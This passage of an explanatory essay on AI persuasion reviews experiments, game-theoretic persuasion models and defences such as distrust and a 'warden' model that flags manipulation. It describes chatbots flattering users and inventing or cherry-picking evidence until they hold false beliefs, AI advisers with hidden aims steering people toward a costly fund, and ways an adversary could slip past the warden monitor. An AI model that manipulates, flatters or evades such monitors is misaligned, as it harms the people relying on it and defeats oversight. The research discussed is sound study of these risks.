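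One possible reason is that people have more knowledge and firmer views on some subjects than on others. The participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, whereas most adults have heard plenty about taxes and immigration. Opinions about presidential candidates seem even harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is more than human campaigners usually achieve, but far less than 23. If this pattern holds, a better persuader would gain the most on subjects the listener knows least about, which for the teacher means the fund.

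People also differ in how easily an AI can persuade them. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more readily in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. The finding about frequent users fits Maynard's suggestion that practice might teach people to judge AI better, though these users may differ from others in many ways besides practice.

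### What lasts and what people do

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the contest volunteers again, typically about ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered about the policies they had discussed, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Any lasting effect from a single 14-minute chat is noteworthy, and it suggests that the volunteers hadn't just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But the AI's advantage over people had shrunk to 1.5 points.

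The effect probably fades fastest early on. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. This would hardly affect an adviser who wants a decision tomorrow, but one who needs the teacher to leave her money in the fund for years would have to keep persuading her. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If each conversation had a lasting effect of two points, ten would move her twenty, but she might also grow tired of the subject or catch him out, as people did in the quiz.

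The fourth experiment in the contest measured donations. Volunteers talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers later gave people a new pound to share, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on how much they shared.

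So the AI's advantage extends beyond opinions to at least small gifts. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people often give to charity willingly. Someone asked to transfer her life savings would also probably sleep on it and talk to her family, which none of the volunteers had reason to do over a pound.

People may also be more careful when others can see what they do, because their reputation is at stake. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say whether they would share it. Participants became much less willing to share posts supporting the theory after an AI model argued against it, but only slightly more willing after one argued for it. That increase could have been due to chance, even with the models that had changed private belief most. If the teacher were similarly cautious about the fund,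 she might believe in it without recommending it to her sister. That would protect her sister, but it would also keep the teacher from hearing her sister's objections.

All these listeners were volunteers, and most were paid to read and reply to a stranger's text messages. In ordinary life the AI would first have to get their attention, as Mercier points out, and people might respond differently to a voice or a face. The contest also left out persuaders the listener already knew. Unlike a canvasser meeting someone for the first time, the teacher's sister can draw on years of closeness, so the AI may have a smaller lead over her than it had over the debaters, unless it has also been writing to the teacher for years.

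The AI in the contest was also only modestly better than the best people, and it lost its lead when it had to write at their speed. It didn't remember earlier conversations with the listener, invent other people to back up its story or practise on a model of her. Its lead shows that human skill isn't the upper limit on persuasion by text, but it gives us only one data point above human skill for guessing how an adversary with all these advantages would do.

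## Whether a listener can fall back on distrust

A persuader with all these advantages might win every argument with the teacher and still not get her money, because she could decide to leave her savings where they are whatever he writes. She would then be falling back on distrust, which means protecting herself by ignoring or discounting a source instead of judging each of its claims. If people can do this reliably, it hardly matters how far the persuader's skill exceeds theirs.

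### When ignoring the speaker is the best response

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and that the listener can't verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver who has to act on what he tells her, when their interests differ. They found that he never reports exactly what he knows, and in effect reveals only which of several ranges it falls in.

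Suppose the adviser knows what share of her savings the teacher would do best to invest. Call it θ. She knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she has to choose a share, a. In a standard version of the model, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, works through, both of them lose more the further her choice is from the one they want:

her loss = (θ − a)²

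his loss = (θ + b − a)²

Here b is his bias, the extra share he would always like her to invest. If she took his figures literally, he would add b to every one of them, so she can't trust an exact figure. But he may still be able to tell her truthfully whether θ is low or high. Say "low" means below some cutoff x. On hearing "low" she invests x/2, the middle of that range, and on hearing "high" she invests (1 + x)/2. He has no reason to lie if, at the cutoff, the share he wants is exactly halfway between those two choices:

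x + b = ½ × (x/2 + (1 + x)/2), which gives x = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and she invests either 15% or 65%. With a bias of 0.25 or more, no cutoff above zero exists, so nothing he says can be informative and her best response is to ignore him.

A swindler's bias is more extreme, because he wants her to transfer the money whether the fund is sound or not. Wolitzky notes that when a sender always wants the same action, every equilibrium is uninformative. If some letter made her more willing to invest, he would send it in every case, so she would learn nothing about the fund from receiving it.

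The argument doesn't depend on the adviser's skill. A brilliant liar and a clumsy one both want the transfer, so she has the same reason to ignore both. But the model assumes that a message can affect the listener only through what she infers from it. A real letter can also frighten her, flatter her or wear her down. So the theory shows that ignoring him is the right policy, but not that she will manage to follow it.

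Ignoring someone also leaves the listener with whatever she believed before. In the example with θ, the teacher would invest half her savings, the middle of the range, because she has no better information. If she already thinks offshore funds are safe, refusing to hear more about them won't protect her.

A listener who ignores an adviser with a small bias loses useful information. Her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 29 percentage points without advice and 18 with advice from someone whose bias is 0.1. Yet two people can get stuck in distrust even when both would gain from talking, because "babbling", in which the speaker says nothing meaningful and the listener takes no notice, is always an equilibrium, so neither has any reason to change alone.

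Even a self-interested speaker can be worth hearing on some questions. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and gains equally from selling either. A buyer who wants at most one can believe the seller about which is better, because he has no reason to mislead her on that question. With the values in the example, his advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. Similarly, if an adviser earns the same commission on every fund, the teacher could believe him when he compares two funds, but not when he tells her to buy one.

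A second adviser can also help. Suppose two rivals both know the truth, and both would hate her to leave all her money in the bank. She can follow their advice when they agree and leave the money there when they don't. If one rival is honest, the other gains nothing by lying, because disagreement keeps the money in the bank. Wolitzky warns that these assumptions may not be realistic, and the method fails completely if one adversary writes both sets of letters.

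### The most that controlling the evidence can achieve

A persuader who can show real evidence has more influence than one who can only talk. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence, while the prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, but he must report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

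In this example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if a defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge never convicts. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 of the 100. He does best with a test that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of these 60 people are guilty, which just meets the judge's threshold, so she convicts them all, even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the test to get as many convictions as possible.

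He can't do any better, because a reasonable listener's beliefs have to average out. She can't expect an investigation to make her more confident on average, or she would already be more confident. If she starts with a belief μ and acts only when her belief reaches a threshold t, then the times when she acts contribute at least (chance of acting) × t to that average. It follows that

chance of acting ≤ μ ÷ t

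For the judge, this is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. If the threshold is no higher than her starting belief, she will act without any persuasion.

A higher threshold protects the teacher. Suppose she thinks 30% of funds like the adviser's are sound. The table shows the most the adviser can achieve at each threshold if he designs the evidence as cleverly as possible.

| How sure she has to be | Chance that she invests | Chance that she invests in an unsound fund |
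|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 75% | 40% | 10% |
| 90% | 33% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% | 0.3% |

At the highest threshold, he can hardly do better than prove to her which funds are sound. Her threshold should depend on what she could lose. If a sound fund would earn her £5,000 and an unsound one would cost her £95,000, she should invest only when she is more than 95% sure. Someone choosing a free e-book or sharing out a £1 bonus has almost nothing to lose, so needs little convincing. The large effects in those low-stakes experiments are therefore compatible with much smaller effects when life savings are at stake.

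The bound covers a whole correspondence, because the teacher's belief before each letter should already be the average of the beliefs she might hold after it. Even with ten thousand letters, the adviser can't exceed it if she correctly accounts for how he chose them. The bound also covers speakers who can lie or hide results. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game with the same listener. If she knows that he could forge the evidence, forging it only makes it less useful to him.

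### What the bound takes for granted

The bound assumes that the judge knows how the prosecutor chose his tests, starts with an accurate estimate of how many defendants are guilty, and updates her beliefs correctly. Real listeners may fail at all three, and an adversary can try to make each failure more likely.

The teacher's starting belief may be wrong. She may think that 30% of funds are sound when only 1% of those that strangers recommend by letter are. If her adviser designs his evidence as the prosecutor did, and she has to be 50% sure before investing, she will buy every sound fund and three out of seven unsound ones. Out of 100 funds recommended by letter, she would buy about 43, of which 42 would be worthless. With an accurate starting belief, she would buy two at most. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (2016) studies speakers and listeners who start with different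 beliefs. If the listener's action depends only on her estimate of some quantity, the speaker can gain from almost any such difference, even where he would gain nothing if they had agreed.

Updating correctly is difficult too. In a LessWrong post also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, an economist considers using the model to study persuasive AI and doubts that anyone could define the set of possible states of the world in most real cases. The teacher would need to think of everything that might be true of the fund, and everything the adviser could have shown her in each case. Wojtowicz found that even choosing which facts to mention can be computationally hard, and fully accounting for someone else's choice is unlikely to be easier.

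### A flatterer and an ideal reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why some people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, they simulated a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and tested what happens when she misunderstands her source.

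The user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure. In each round, she states an opinion, which is more likely to be the one she currently leans towards. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence. If the claim is true, each piece has a 60% chance of supporting it. In a fraction π of rounds, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, making something up if necessary. In the rest, it is impartial and reports one of the two pieces at random.

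A user who takes the chatbot to be impartial multiplies her odds by 1.5 (60% ÷ 40%) for each piece of evidence. To go from even odds to 99% confidence in a falsehood, she needs 12 more misleading pieces than accurate ones. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and found that users very rarely became this confident in a falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but did so significantly more often even when π was only 0.1. When the chatbot always flattered the user, she did so in half the conversations, because she ended up certain of whichever opinion she had happened to express first.

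If a claim is false, an ideal reasoner who starts at 50% and understands her source should, on average, become 99% sure of it in at most one conversation in 99. This user far exceeds that limit because, although she reasons without error, she is wrong about how the chatbot chooses what to tell her.

Preventing the chatbot from making things up helps but doesn't solve the problem. When the user states the false opinion, a truthful flatterer can support it unless both pieces of evidence go against it, which happens 36% of the time, so she hears misleading evidence 64% of the time instead of 40%. When she states the true opinion, she hears misleading evidence only 16% of the time. If the chatbot always flatters, most of what she hears supports the falsehood once she is about 71% sure of it. Hearing three more misleading pieces than accurate ones is enough to take her past that point.

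Chandra and colleagues then made the user suspicious. She knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, started out thinking every value of π equally likely, and judged both whether the claim was true and how sycophantic the chatbot was as the conversation went on. This made false certainty much rarer at every level of sycophancy. When the chatbot flattered her nearly all the time, she soon noticed and discounted what it said, so her confidence in the claim stayed close to 50% and she was neither fooled nor able to learn the truth.

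The informed user was still more vulnerable than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, because such a chatbot is useful often enough to keep her listening. Within this range, a chatbot that stuck to the truth misled her more often than one that invented evidence, probably because selective facts leave fewer signs of flattery. This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies to the average over all the chatbots she thought possible. A chatbot with a particular value of π can mislead her more than that average, and an adversary would look for such values.

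Knowing that a source may be biased therefore protects a listener best against a crude deceiver. The simulated chatbot wasn't steering the user toward any particular belief, but the teacher's adviser has one he wants the teacher to adopt, so he has even more reason to give bad advice sparingly.

### Refusing arguments one can't answer

Since people can't calculate like the simulated user, they may need a simpler rule. The blogger Scott Alexander defends one in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in January 2013. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the replies to them. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were about equally convincing but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong.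 He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe.

His rule is to refuse to change his mind in such a field, even when he can't say what is wrong with an argument. The justification is a simple piece of probability:

new odds = old odds × (chance of so convincing an argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of one if it is false)

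If a false claim is as likely as a true one to come with a convincing argument, the argument shouldn't change a listener's odds that the claim is true. Suppose a clumsy swindler can write a convincing letter for a bad fund 10% of the time, while honest advisers can write one for a good fund 80% of the time. A convincing letter then multiplies the odds that the fund is good by eight. If a much better swindler succeeds 80% of the time, the same letter is no evidence either way. The more skilled the listener thinks dishonest advisers are, the less a good argument should move her, even if their skill is superhuman.

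But she has to know, or at least suspect, how skilled they are. A person used to clumsy swindlers will go on multiplying by eight. She also has to stop herself from acting on an argument that seems right. The gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's experiment needed only to say no for two hours, and at least two of them failed. It may be easier not to read the letters at all, or to make a rule in advance, such as never investing with anyone who wrote to her first.

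Alexander acknowledges that people who reject every strange-sounding argument will also reject the correct ones, and he points out that in some circles it sounds strange to say that astrology doesn't work. He mostly limits his own refusals to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never learn to reject strange arguments. They are more likely to fall for pseudoscience or extremism, but in his view only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

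The rule also depends on having someone else to trust. Alexander still had beliefs about ancient history, but he let the professors decide what they were. If the teacher refuses all arguments about funds and does what her bank recommends, an adversary can impersonate the bank or take over the account of someone she already listens to. Her refusal to hear objections would then make it harder for anyone to warn her.

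For a single decision, one can estimate when it is worth refusing all advice. Suppose each honest letter about investments would earn the teacher £100 and each dishonest one would cost her £20,000. She would do better to refuse them all if more than about one in 200 were dishonest. With advice about gardening, where a bad tip might cost her £20, she would do better to listen unless most of the letters were dishonest. People can save their refusals for large decisions that they can't undo, rather than trusting or distrusting everyone.

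### Whether people do retreat

Mercier expects people to become stubborn when vigilance fails, but people usually need some reason to suspect a particular speaker before they retreat from him. In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, which describes how people acquire such reasons. Over their lives, people build up ideas about what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to respond. Once someone recognises a compliment as a sales tactic, it means something different to her, and she may turn against the person who gave it. The model explains why a familiar trick can backfire, but it gives less reason to expect resistance to a tactic that nobody has learned to recognise.

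Recognising a tactic doesn't always make people withdraw. In two cases that Chandra and colleagues discuss, long conversations with chatbots convinced Allan Brooks that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, and Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, that he was living in a false universe. Transcripts show that both men came to suspect the chatbot of flattering them but continued the conversations anyway. In other studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people took a chatbot less seriously once they noticed that it always agreed with them, while others thought its behaviour acceptable or even desirable. One participant described it as manipulation, "just not in a bad way".

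These users may have been reluctant to give up the chatbot because they enjoyed its company or wanted it to be right. The teacher could easily be in the same position after a year of friendly letters, because once her correspondent matters to her, she has more to lose by distrusting them than she did at the start.

Labels have done little to make people fall back on distrust in the available experiments. In the e-book study by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and clear labels removed only about a seventh of the chatbot's influence. Readers may not have minded the influence, since only a book was at stake. A label that only identified a message as written by AI would give a reader even less to go on, because she wouldn't know what the AI was trying to get her to do.

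General warnings also may not help people tell honest advisers from dishonest ones if they reduce trust in every adviser equally. Levine described the same problem in lie detection.

### An AI adviser that flags manipulation

A warning may work better if it comes during the conversation and concerns what the speaker has just said. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with a second AI system, the warden, which reads a person's conversation with an AI adviser. After each of the adviser's messages, the warden either stays silent or privately warns the person that the adviser may be manipulating her and suggests how to respond. It can't block anything or see the adviser's private reasoning.

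The 120 participants each made four decisions: which candidate to hire, whether to give a coding assistant access to their files, which strategy to present to a board, and which of three simulated funds to invest in. The adviser had a hidden aim in two of the four decisions, chosen at random. In the investment task, for example, it tried to steer people towards a worse fund with a high broker's fee. The experiment also varied access to the warden, which some participants had for all their decisions and others for none.

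Advisers with a hidden aim got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The reduction was largest for the investment decision, at 45 percentage points, and smallest for the hiring decision, where the 19-point reduction was not statistically significant. Some people would have made the bad choice without any manipulation, so the 65.4% overstates the advisers' influence, but the difference between the two groups still measures the warden's effect.

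People evidently can pull back from a persuader when they get a warning at the right moment. The warden ran on a weaker model than the adviser. In simulated conversations, with AI systems in place of the people, even wardens much less capable than the adviser reduced its success by an average of 21.2 points. A weaker model may be enough because noticing that a broker keeps returning to one fund is easier than thinking of a way to sell it.

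The warden also made people reject some good advice. Honest advisers succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often when it was present. In the investment task, it sometimes flagged an honest adviser's focus on the best average return as possible manipulation, and reinforced the fears of people already worried about the worst case. When it made people wary of sharing a folder, however, they usually made the sensible compromise of offering only the files the assistant needed.

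That trade is worthwhile only if dishonest advisers are common enough. If following a dishonest adviser does as much harm as rejecting an honest one, the warden does more good than harm only when at least one adviser in five is dishonest. If following a dishonest adviser does ten times as much harm, one in 42 is enough.

The bigger question is what would happen if the adviser prepared to get past the warden, which it didn't try to do in this experiment. The warden was a computer program running on a model that anybody can use, so an adversary could write thousands of letters, test them on his own copy and send the teacher only those that drew no warning. Finding letters that work on her is much harder, because he has no copy of her to practise on. Her two defences may still be stronger together, since a letter written to avoid a warning might be too dull or too careful to persuade her.

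Participants also trusted the warden, rating it 3.9 out of 5 on average. An adversary might therefore benefit from offering the teacher a warden of his own, which would warn her about her sister's messages and approve of his.

### Growing suspicious when errors go unnoticed

A warden could help the teacher starting with the first letter, but distrust learned from experience takes time. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people grew warier of Claude within ten questions, but they knew some of the answers and could check what it told them. Listeners often can't do this, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners mostly missed inaccurate claims.

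The chance of noticing a false claim matters a great deal. If the teacher notices half of the adviser's false claims, she has about a 3% chance of missing five in a row. If she notices one in a hundred, she has a 37% chance of missing a hundred in a row. If the only false claim that matters is about the fund, she may notice it only when she tries to withdraw her money.

The teacher can sometimes become suspicious without catching an error. The informed user in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues never learns which of the chatbot's statements are false, but she works out that it is flattering her from the way its replies follow her opinions. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of what she had said, was harder for her to detect when it did so very often. The teacher could run a similar test by asking an assistant about the fund twice, sounding keen once and doubtful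 once. If it agrees with her both times, she has learned that its agreement means little, even if she knows nothing about offshore funds.

That test won't catch her adviser, because he recommends the fund whatever she says. But his fixed aim leaves a pattern across his letters. He may bring up money whether he is writing about gardening, the news or her health, or he may give even-handed advice on every subject except one. To spot this, she would have to look back over months of letters instead of judging each one as it arrives. He can make the pattern fainter by mentioning the fund less often, but then he has fewer chances to persuade her.

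Other people's losses can teach her faster than her own. If only one victim in a hundred discovers the fraud and reports it, an adversary who robs ten people will probably never be reported, while one who robs a million will cause 10,000 reports. He can change his name, but a warning about unsolicited letters recommending offshore funds would still apply to him. Robbing more people gives him more practice, but it also leaves more victims who can warn others. This protection is weakest against a persuader who practises on simulated people and then writes to only a few real ones, or whose victims all receive reassuring statements until the money is gone.
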